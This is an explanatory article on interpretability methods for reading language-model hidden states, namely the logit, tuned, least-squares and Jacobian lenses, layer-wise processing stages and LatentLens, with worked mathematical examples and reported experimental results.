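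Another test used prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. Earlier research with the logit lens had found that early layers were often less affected by such examples than the final output, but the logit lens didn't work on BLOOM or GPT-Neo. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in both families. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Although the translators were trained to match the final output, their early readings were more accurate in this test, so they weren't just repeating the model's eventual answer.

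Belrose and colleagues also tried to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that make a model ignore its task. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer on normal prompts, then flagged unusual patterns. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task, one such detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1.00 means it separated normal from altered prompts perfectly. A simpler method, which needs no translation because it never decodes the states into words, also scored 1.00. It measures only how far a middle-layer state lies from the usual ones, and the tuned lens beat it on just one of nine tasks.

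### Reusing a translator on a fine-tuned model

A translator that captures something stable about how a model arranges its states should still work after the model is trained a little further. Belrose and colleagues tested this by taking the translators from LLaMA 13B, a general language model from Meta, and combining them with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned for chat.

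On general web text, the copied lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, the two lenses did not differ significantly. A token of English text often spans about four bytes, so the largest gap would be more than one bit per token, but the copied lens still did much better than the logit lens. The result suggests that fine-tuning for chat mostly preserves the representations in the intermediate layers. Researchers can therefore often reuse one set of translators for many versions of a model.

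### Stitching networks together

Earlier work on model stitching suggested that a simple map might connect distant layers. In this method, which Belrose and colleagues trace to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, researchers take the bottom layers of one trained network and the top layers of another, and train only a map between them. If the combined network works well, the first network's states contain the information that the second network's top layers use, in a form that the map can convert. Later studies found that an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) can join separately trained networks with very little loss in performance.

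There is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to use the same directions for the same features, so stitching them together requires a conversion. The tuned lens uses such a conversion within one model to join an intermediate layer to the unembedding. Its success shows that stitching also works between different depths.

Stitching also shows how to interpret such a success. A matrix that joins network A to network B shows that their states have similar content in different arrangements. It doesn't show that A was converting its features into B's format, since A has never had any contact with B. A matrix fitted between an early layer and the last layer of a single model provides the same kind of evidence. Although a physical path connects these layers, the fit alone doesn't show that the model carries out the matrix's translation along it.

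### Least-squares shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted similar maps by a simpler method. For any pair of layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$, they look for the matrix that best turns the earlier state into the later one:

$$\min_A \sum_s \lVert A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)} \rVert^2,$$

where s runs over the training sentences. There is no offset. The target is the later state itself, not the output distribution, and ordinary linear regression solves the problem with much less computation than the tuned lens needs.

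The choice of target affects what the map learns. If one coordinate of the later state has a very large variance, errors in that coordinate dominate the squared error, even if the unembedding barely uses it. The tuned lens's KL loss penalizes such errors only if they affect the output. Regression, by contrast, must fit the whole later state, including content that plays no part in the next word.

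Yom Din and colleagues used the 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer version of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. They fitted the maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position per sentence, and tested them on 3,000 more. In both models, the maps predicted later states better than reusing the earlier state unchanged. The difference was larger in BERT, where the unchanged state was a useless approximation between most pairs of layers.

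The fitted map also improved the predictions. In GPT-2's early layers, the map's top token matched the model's own 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's top ten 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the map's exact-match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. These figures overstate how much information about the text the earliest layers contain, because a fitted matrix can learn which words usually follow the current one.

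Much of this problem doesn't arise with BERT, because Yom Din and colleagues decoded only positions where they had replaced the word with a blank. Every state started from the same vector, apart from its place in the sentence, so a decoder couldn't look up what usually follows the current word. Over the first ten layers, the unembedding almost never agreed with BERT's final choice, while the fitted map matched it more than 25% of the time from layer 3 onwards. Some of these matches may be guesses based on common words or sentence position, but for many of the others, context must have reached the blank early.

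In one sentence, BERT had to fill in a missing word to say when a man named Aldridge had shoulder surgery. At layer 12, the logit lens gave words such as "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the fitted map gave 2009, 2008 and 2010. BERT's final answers were months, such as "september", so the fitted map gave the right kind of word, a date, but not the final answer. Across 50 sentences and all layers, a human judge rated 85.4% of the fitted map's top five words grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% for the logit lens.

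The maps also worked on text from a different source than the text they were fitted on. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps fitted on Wikipedia with maps fitted on news sentences, accuracy in BERT changed by about 1% or less. In GPT-2 it fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other. The maps therefore depend more on the model than on the topic, although the topic still has some effect in GPT-2.

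Another of their experiments helps explain why a map that uses only one position can do so well. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they replaced individual parts of the later layers with linear approximations. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation steps, even though only attention brings in information from other positions. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that much of this exchange finishes in the early layers. If so, a middle-layer state often already contains most of the context it will get, and the map doesn't need input from other positions.

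Yom Din and colleagues also used their maps for early exit, where a model stops once its confidence in an intermediate prediction is high enough. To match the full 24-layer GPT-2 on 95% of predictions, the model could skip an average of 3.3 layers with the fitted map and 1.4 with the raw state, so more than 20 layers still had to run. A linear map is good at recovering a rough guess from an early state, but the remaining layers do a lot that it can't reproduce.

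A later variant shows more clearly that such maps need not be changes of coordinates. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the state through a bottleneck with 1% of its width before expanding it again. In a model with 1,600 coordinates, this reduces the state to 16 numbers. A rotation loses no information, but this map discards almost every direction in the space. It approximates a later state and need not preserve the content of the earlier one.

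### What a good fit proves

The success of the fitted maps shows that early states often contain information about the output that the unembedding misses but a linear map can recover. This is evidence that a garbled logit lens reading doesn't always mean an empty state. The maps' success doesn't show that the model itself rotates its features into the final arrangement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that information can be decodable from a state without playing any causal part in the prediction.

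A fitted matrix can suggest a rotation that never happened. Suppose the early state is (1, 0) when the prompt is about France and (−1, 0) when it is about Japan. The unembedding's row for Paris is (0, 1) and its row for Tokyo is (0, −1), so both tokens get a logit of 0 from either state. The later layers look up the capital and add (0, 1) to the France state and (0, −1) to the Japan state. This gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the model answers correctly.

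Ignoring normalisation, a translator that rotates the early states by 90 degrees anticlockwise turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (−1, 0) into (0, −1). Its logits match the model's final logits exactly, so the KL loss is zero. But the model didn't rotate anything, since the country is still on the first coordinate at the end and the capital is new content on the second. A matrix that turns (x, y) into (x, x) also gives a KL loss of zero, because the unembedding doesn't use the first coordinate. Fitting with squared error, as Yom Din and colleagues do, would rule out the rotation here, because the first coordinate has to stay as it was. Even then, the fitted matrix would show only that the capital can be predicted from the country.

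A tuned lens would also work on nostalgebraist's imaginary model with a rotation at every layer, because one matrix can undo any series of rotations. A translator with low loss therefore doesn't show whether the model rotates its features or leaves them in place and adds an answer.

Some direct evidence also suggests that a translator adds structure of its own. Belrose and colleagues decoded the main directions that attention writes into the residual stream in a small Pythia model and scored how closely related the resulting words were. The average score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens. When they shuffled the weights at random, which destroys any meaning in the directions, the score still rose from 0.070 to 0.116, so most of the apparent improvement did not depend on the directions being meaningful.

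## The view that the translation should follow cause and effect

A tuned lens is trained on pairs of early states and final outputs, so it can rely on any pattern that links the two, whether or not the model uses that pattern. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how the final state would respond to a small change in the early state, average that response over many texts, and use the average as the translation matrix.

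### The derivative of one state with respect to another

The derivative of a function is the ratio of a tiny change in its output to the tiny change in its input that caused it. At x = 3, the function x² has a derivative of 6, so raising x by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.006. When a function takes and returns several numbers, each output has a derivative with respect to each input. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input.

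For example, the function f(x, y) = (x + 2y, xy) has this Jacobian at the point (3, 1):

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the table by a small input change of (0, 0.01) gives a predicted output change of (0.02, 0.03), and the output does go from (5, 3) to (5.02, 3.03). At the point (0, 0), the table's bottom row changes to (0, 0). Unless a function is linear, its Jacobian at a point describes it only near that point.

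In a transformer, the Jacobian relates an input $h_{\ell,t}$, the state after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, to an output $h_{L,t'}$, the final state at position $t'$. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a state can affect only its own position and later ones. For one pair of positions in the largest GPT-2, the Jacobian would have 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns. It describes how the final state at $t'$ changes when $h_{\ell,t}$ changes slightly and the states at all other positions in layer $\ell$ stay fixed.

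Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians into a single matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers source positions t, target positions t' at or after t, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's pretraining data. The method requires no training. It uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a model learns. Each backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once, so each prompt needs as many passes as the state has coordinates. Ten prompts already gave a usable lens, and the rest added modest improvements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target is the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

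To decode a state, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the formula becomes the logit lens, with its scores turned into probabilities. This happens at the last layer, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, because $h_\ell$ is already the final state there, so any change to $h_\ell$ is the same change to the final state.

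The residual stream makes the relation between the two lenses clearer. The final state is $h_\ell$ plus the later updates, so at a single position

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}=I+\frac{\partial\,(u_{\ell+1}+\dots+u_L)}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix I. The Jacobian lens also includes how the later updates respond to the early state, averaged over many texts. If the later layers leave a feature unchanged, both lenses read it along the same direction.

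The matrix can carry a state forward to the unembedding, and it can also carry each token's row of the unembedding back to layer $\ell$ through the product $W_U J_\ell$. Each row of this product is a direction in the early residual stream that corresponds to one token, and a researcher can add or remove it to see what the model does. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the method, describes how Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the spider direction for the ant direction in Sonnet 4.5. The model's answer to how many legs the animal that spins webs has changed from 8 to 6. Any particular prompt still needs a test like this, since the matrix records only an average effect.

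### Averaging over texts and later positions

A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses a concept in that prompt. Slightly strengthening "France" in the state may raise the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals, or may raise "French" in a question about languages. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over unrelated texts to keep the effects they share. Suppose that strengthening "France" by one unit raises the score of the token "France" by 1 in every text, but raises "Paris" by 1 in only one text out of 20. The average matrix then gives "France" a weight of 1 and "Paris" a weight of 0.05.

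Averaging reduces accuracy on individual prompts. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) describes a Jacobian for a single input, computed with certain nonlinear steps held fixed, that reproduces the model's output almost exactly. But that matrix changes with every input, so it can't give a word a stable direction at each layer.

Later positions matter because a model often computes information well before using it. In "France, whose capital is", the state at "France" is unlikely to make "Paris" the next token, but it can affect the prediction several tokens later through attention. Gurnee and colleagues therefore interpret the top words as those the state tends to make the model produce now or later, so the next token may not be among them.

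Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive all this averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final state. Two factors between 0 and 1 measure how consistent that effect is, $\rho_\tau$ across later positions and $\rho_c$ across texts. A direction with an average effect of 2, a position score of 0.9 and a text score of 0.1 gets a response of 0.18. A direction with a quarter of that effect but scores of 0.9 on both gets a larger response, 0.41. A topic that influences a whole document would score well, but content whose effect reverses in texts where statements mean their opposite would not.

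Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, in which they could control how long a hidden property lasted and how fast it changed. The lens's response to the property changed as the theory predicted.

They also warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. For example, a quarter turn clockwise and a quarter turn anticlockwise each preserve all the information in a state, but the average of their matrices is zero, which erases everything. Starting from the middle layer of four open models, Ostrow and colleagues compared how strongly individual Jacobians stretch vectors with how strongly their average does, and found a visible difference.

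Some position pairs also matter much more than others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that a small minority of pairs made up most of the total. They built a lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs. Across six tasks, it ranked a known intermediate concept in the top ten at an average of 22.1 layer-and-position combinations, up from 18.7. With only the strongest 1%, the average fell to 16.5. The weaker pairs seem to add mostly noise, although 1% is too few. The result comes from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

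### Which faults the derivative can repair

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in representation between layers. The cat-and-dog examples show how far this is true.

In the rotation example, cat starts as (0, 1) and dog as (−1, 0). If the later layers turn every state 90 degrees clockwise, their Jacobian is the same at every point and in every text:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

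The translation sends (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the lens decodes both words correctly. If the amount of turning varied between texts, the average would capture only the part of the turning that the texts share.

The Jacobian lens cannot correct a constant offset, however, because its formula has no offset term. In that example, the early layers add (0, 3) to every state and the later layers subtract it again. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect how the output responds to a change in the input, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the lens wrongly decodes the cat state (2, 3) to dog, as the logit lens does.

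An offset would be easy to add to the Jacobian lens. Yan and colleagues give the offset for the best linear fit as the average final state minus the matrix times the average early state. If cat and dog are equally common, the early average is (1, 4) and the final average is (1, 1). With the identity as the matrix, the offset is (0, −3), which is exactly the missing correction. But an offset also adds the same words to every reading. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the tuned lens's offset, so the improvement in its predictions there did not depend on the input. Leaving out the offset keeps the Jacobian lens from gaining accuracy in this way, but also leaves real offsets uncorrected.

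Whether the lens can fix an oversized coordinate depends on how the later layers reduce it. If they multiply a value of 100 by 0.01, the derivative is 0.01, so the lens shrinks the value too. The probability of cat in the earlier example recovers from 51% to about 82%. If they subtract a fixed 100, the derivative is 1 and the value stays large. Coordinates with extreme values also appear in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, where the lens performed badly.

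No choice of matrix helps when the state doesn't yet contain the needed information, as in the earlier prompts about France and Japan.

### Why a derivative can ignore what a regression predicts

The difference between the Jacobian lens and a fitted map is easiest to see with a single early coordinate x, which is 1 when the text is about France and 0 when it isn't. Suppose that the later layers keep this value as the France coordinate and also compute a Paris coordinate:

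$$\text{France}=x,\qquad \text{Paris}=3x^2-2x^3.$$

The Paris formula gives 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1, and follows an S-shaped curve in between. The early state contains France but not Paris, which the later layers have not yet computed.

A regression fits the late values to the early values in the data. Paris is higher by 1 whenever x is higher by 1, so its slope is 1. France also has a slope of 1, so the fitted map decodes a state with x = 1 as both words. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives. The derivative of the Paris formula is 6x − 6x², which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, while the derivative for France is 1, so the lens decodes only France. In this case the lens shows what the early layer contains, while the regression includes a result that the model hasn't computed yet.

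This depends on x staying at the flat ends of the curve. If x takes other values, the derivative picks up Paris as well:

| Values of x in the data | Regression slope for Paris | Average derivative for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Normal distribution, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The match in the last row is no coincidence. Yan and colleagues use a result from statistics called Stein's lemma to show that the average Jacobian equals the regression slope whenever the inputs follow a normal distribution. For one coordinate with density p, mean μ and variance σ², integration by parts gives

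$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]=-\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)(x-\mu)]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

because a normal density satisfies p'(x) = −p(x)(x − μ)/σ². The last expression is the regression slope. The two also agree for any distribution if the function is linear, since its slope is the same everywhere.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear readout of the model's expected later states. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a correction for this, so their identity holds, but the correction may be too large for the approximation to be good. A perfect match would also weaken the case for the Jacobian lens, as in the last row of the table, where the derivative reads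 Paris from the early state just as strongly as the regression does.

In a real transformer, the regression slope and the derivative can differ even with normally distributed states, because the final state also depends on other positions. Suppose the later layers copy Paris from another position, where it is present whenever x is 1, without using x. The regression still gives Paris a slope of 1, since x and Paris occur together. The derivative is 0, because changing x while holding the other position fixed has no effect on Paris. This is the most solid sense in which the Jacobian lens follows cause and effect, and it doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

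But the derivative can also miss a real cause. In the example with the S-shaped curve, France causes Paris, since changing x from 1 to 0 removes Paris completely. The derivative is 0 only because it measures the effect of a tiny change, and the curve is flat at x = 1. If the later layers passed France itself through the same curve instead of keeping it unchanged, its derivative would be 0 too. The lens would then read nothing from the state, even though the state contains France and the model uses it. On the steep part of the curve, the lens overestimates Paris. At x = 0.5, the derivative is 1.5, so the lens gives Paris a score of 0.75, when the true final value is 0.5.

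Yom Din and colleagues' maps are regressions, but the tuned lens is only analogous to one because its KL loss depends only on the final word probabilities. If the model is about to output "Paris", there is therefore even less reason to expect "France" from the tuned lens than from a regression. Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens often shows the eventual output without first showing that step.

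### Where the readings make sense

*J-Space* gives a small example from Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, it showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

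Gurnee and colleagues mapped the useful range more thoroughly in Sonnet 4.5. They examined 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third, the readings are mostly noise. No small group of tokens scores clearly above the rest, and the top token rarely stays the same from one position to the next. The directions for different tokens also lie in a small part of the residual stream, which makes them hard to tell apart.

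From about layer 38 to layer 92, the readings usually contain recognisable concepts. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". In the last few layers, it switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

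In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens almost never give the same top token, and both are noisy. Their readings begin to converge around layer 62 and become nearly identical in the last few layers, as the formula requires. The Jacobian lens therefore adds the most roughly between layers 38 and 62, where it begins to show concepts that the logit lens usually misses.

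Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early noise comes from the model or the lens. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that an average derivative can't translate across so many layers. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they found that errors from curved functions and from non-normal states both grew with the distance from the early layer to the final one.

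An experiment that partly avoids the lens suggests that the model itself also changes at about layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. Using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, they measured how close the state at each layer was to the state for each unblended country. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. However, when the input contained an unblended country name, the lens began to show the country after only a few layers, so the early layers were not completely unreadable.

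Even in the middle layers, the lens doesn't always give a clear reading. It has one direction for each vocabulary token, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears at best as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and a concept that no single token names may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues tried to derive directions for longer phrases but expect better methods are possible. The lens also doesn't show how the model relates concepts, even if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank highly. Some lists made no sense to the researchers, who couldn't tell whether the cause was noise, a concept without a one-token name or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

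The lens also covers only a small part of the residual stream. The roughly 25 token directions typically active at any one position together account for at most 10% of the variation in the state beyond what random directions would explain. Ostrow and colleagues show that this percentage is a poor measure of importance, because the lens selects directions by their effect on later states, and a direction with a large effect can account for very little of the variation. The remaining 90% or so includes grammatical and bookkeeping information that the model uses without putting it into words.

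## The view that early layers hold something other than a prediction

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all describe a state through words that the model might output. An early state may mostly hold other information, such as the current token, its position and a little about the neighbouring tokens. If so, even a decoder that reads the right directions can't return the next word. This would explain why the logit lens often returns the input token on BLOOM and OPT, and perhaps also why the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5.

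### From the current token to the next

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, point out that each state both helps predict the output at its own position and supplies information that other positions need. To see how the content of states changes with depth, they trained small transformers with the same architecture and text but different tasks. They estimated the mutual information between a state and a token, the number of bits by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token. To do this, they sorted 5 million states per layer into 10,000 clusters and used each state's cluster in place of its vector. In the model that predicts the next word, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In a model trained like BERT to restore words, information about the input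 token also fell at first, but it rose again in the top two layers.

This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the unembedding. Rotating every state in a layer wouldn't change the clusters, so a change of feature directions alone can't produce the trend. However, clustering mostly picks up the directions with the largest variance, so it could miss an early prediction in a low-variance direction. Voita and colleagues call such estimates difficult and use other methods for the rest of their analysis.

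### Stages of processing by depth

The early layers' processing of the current token is called detokenization. A tokenizer often splits a word or name into pieces that mean little separately, and the early layers seem to join them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which reported neurons that respond to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

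Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, make detokenization the first of four stages. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, but deleting or moving the first layer ruined the output. Combining this with other measurements, some of which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they propose the following sequence:

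| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention favours the previous five tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds properties that may help later predictions | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those properties into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway through |
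| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The evidence for detokenization is fairly direct. In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token. The result of deleting the first layer is less specific evidence, because later layers would fail without their usual input whatever the first layer did.

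The case for the second stage is partly circular as an explanation of the logit lens's failures, because the claim that these layers make little progress towards a prediction comes from the logit lens. The count of token-promoting neurons also depends on the unembedding, since a neuron qualifies only if its output weights strongly raise a few tokens' final scores. The count would leave out a neuron that promoted "cat" along an early direction that later layers converted into one the unembedding can decode. The tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models, so some of the apparent lack of progress there probably comes from the final decoder.

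The stages also describe average behavior. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can overlap, and that particular kinds of tokens may follow a different pattern. The number of stages isn't settled either. Curth and colleagues describe a rival scheme with three stages, in which a model mixes in context, compresses it and then refines the result for the task.

Curth and colleagues also tested how information moves through the model without decoding any words. They changed one family relation in a story, which changed the model's answer, then restored the original state at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer returned. Models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relations was longer. This kind of test can reveal work in layers that the unembedding can't read.

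### Common words at the top of early readings

If the first layers have little context, a decoder trained to match the output should mostly return common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages at random points and decoded every layer with the tuned lens, using its developers' published translators. To classify the top token at each layer, they divided the vocabulary by frequency into the 10 most common tokens, the next 90, the next 900 and all the rest. The first group makes up about a quarter of the text.

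At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top-ranked tokens changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top-ranked token was outside the 100 most common, it almost always changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as context becomes available.

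They also recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction first ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This gap could appear even if the model doesn't work out determiners sooner, because a decoder that returns "the" by default will seem to predict it early whenever "the" is also the final prediction. Using the last time that a token entered the top ranks gave similar results, but that measure doesn't rule out a default that persists until other evidence arrives.

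For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "City" is a likely continuation of "New York" whatever the question was, so local word statistics may partly explain why it appears early.

The logit lens gave the opposite result, with early top tokens mostly from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to failed decoding, since these less common tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2, a token chosen at random would be one of them 98% of the time.

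### Whose guess is it?

A rival reading is that the frequent words come from the translator. The model's training scores only its final output, so nothing directly rewards it for a good guess at layer 1. Translator training does reward this. Suppose a state carried no information about the text, so that the translator had to return one distribution q every time. Its average loss would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)\Big]-\sum_v \bar p(v)\log q(v),$$

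where $p$ is the model's final distribution for a text and $\bar p$ is its average over texts. Only the last term depends on q, and the loss is smallest when $q=\bar p$. The best uninformed translator therefore returns the model's average token frequencies. If the state reveals only the current token, the best output is the average of the model's predictions after that token. For "of" this will probably favour "the".

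Gupta and colleagues give nearly the same argument to explain why the model should predict common words when information is limited. But the argument holds equally well if the model makes no prediction and the translator supplies the common words.

They ran two checks for a bias in the tuned lens. In the first, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts. The tuned lens matched the model's final averages even in early layers, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This rules out inflated probabilities, but not the fallback. Suppose "the" has an average probability of 6% and every other token has less. A translator that always returned these averages would pass the check, but "the" would be its top token on every text.

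For the second check, they retrained the translators for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is harder to reconcile with the fallback, because predicting "the" now did very little to lower the training loss. It may be because the unembedding row for "the" is similar to the row for "a" or "his", so that raising the scores of those words also raises the score of "the". A more direct test would be to pair each state with the output for an unrelated text, fit a translator to these pairs, and count the common words it returns.

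Gupta and colleagues add that a bias in the training loss should affect every layer, whereas common words dominate only the early ones. This is evidence against a constant bias, but the fallback to common words should fade with depth, as the states gain information about the output.

Both readings allow early states to carry some information about the next token. About a fifth of the common words chosen at early layers are still the choice at the final layer, which is probably more than a decoder that always returned the same token could achieve. An early state must at least contain the current token, which alone makes some continuations more likely than others.

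Another of their experiments gives better evidence about the model because it doesn't use the tuned lens. They took the state at the answer position of a prompt about a text's sentiment and inserted it at the same layer and position in a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D. Past a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. So the early state at that position didn't yet determine even the type of answer, and the model could still gather the options from the rest of the prompt.

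The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch in three of the four models. The predicted layer was the first at which the valid options filled the top ranks. In Llama3-8B the method failed, partly because "neutral" ranked among the top words although it wasn't an option. The success in the other three models supports using the lens in the middle layers but doesn't show where the common words at layer 1 come from.

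### Comparing a state with other states

If an early state represents a word in context, one natural way to describe it is by finding other words in context with similar states. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a small network maps that vector into the input space of a language model. The researchers call the result a visual token.

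LatentLens first runs about 3 million image captions through the language model and stores the states of the caption tokens at eight layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary token. To describe a visual token, it finds the stored states from any of these layers with the highest cosine similarity and returns the words and captions they came from. For an image patch of a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

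Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the top five words related to the patch or its image. On 1,020 examples, its judgments matched those of human annotators 84.4% of the time. Across 15 models, LatentLens gave an interpretable description for 68% of visual tokens. The figure was 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparison with the model's input embeddings.

Asking which word comes next can be the wrong way to read a representation. In an image of written words, LatentLens returned "couch" at a patch showing that word, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Both readings may be accurate, but only the first describes the patch. In nine of the models, the researchers trained only the mapping network and computed the loss only on the caption, so nothing trained the model to output a word at an image position.

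The tuned lens barely helped. Krojer and colleagues trained it on visual tokens in four of these nine models and measured the percentage of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers:

| Method | OLMo-7B with CLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Tuned lens | 25.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| LatentLens | 72.3 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 62.3 |

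The best gain from the tuned lens was 1.8 points, and the other three models did worse with it than with the logit lens. In OLMo-7B with CLIP, the tuned lens improved the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. If the model's final output at an image position doesn't describe the patch, a translator that matches this output well will discard the description. A badly fitted translator could also cause the loss. These translators were trained on about 1.15 million visual tokens, compared with roughly 66 million text tokens in the original recipe.

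The 68% figure may overstate how interpretable the visual tokens are. The stored captions describe pictures, so their words are more likely to suit an image than the word fragments in a general vocabulary. Some matches are also generic. When the researchers trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, about 38% of its visual tokens still counted as interpretable, mostly through words such as "background". But LatentLens scored only 12% after 100 steps of training the mapping network, so it doesn't find a convincing match for every vector. Krojer and colleagues haven't tested whether the descriptions predict how the model uses a patch.

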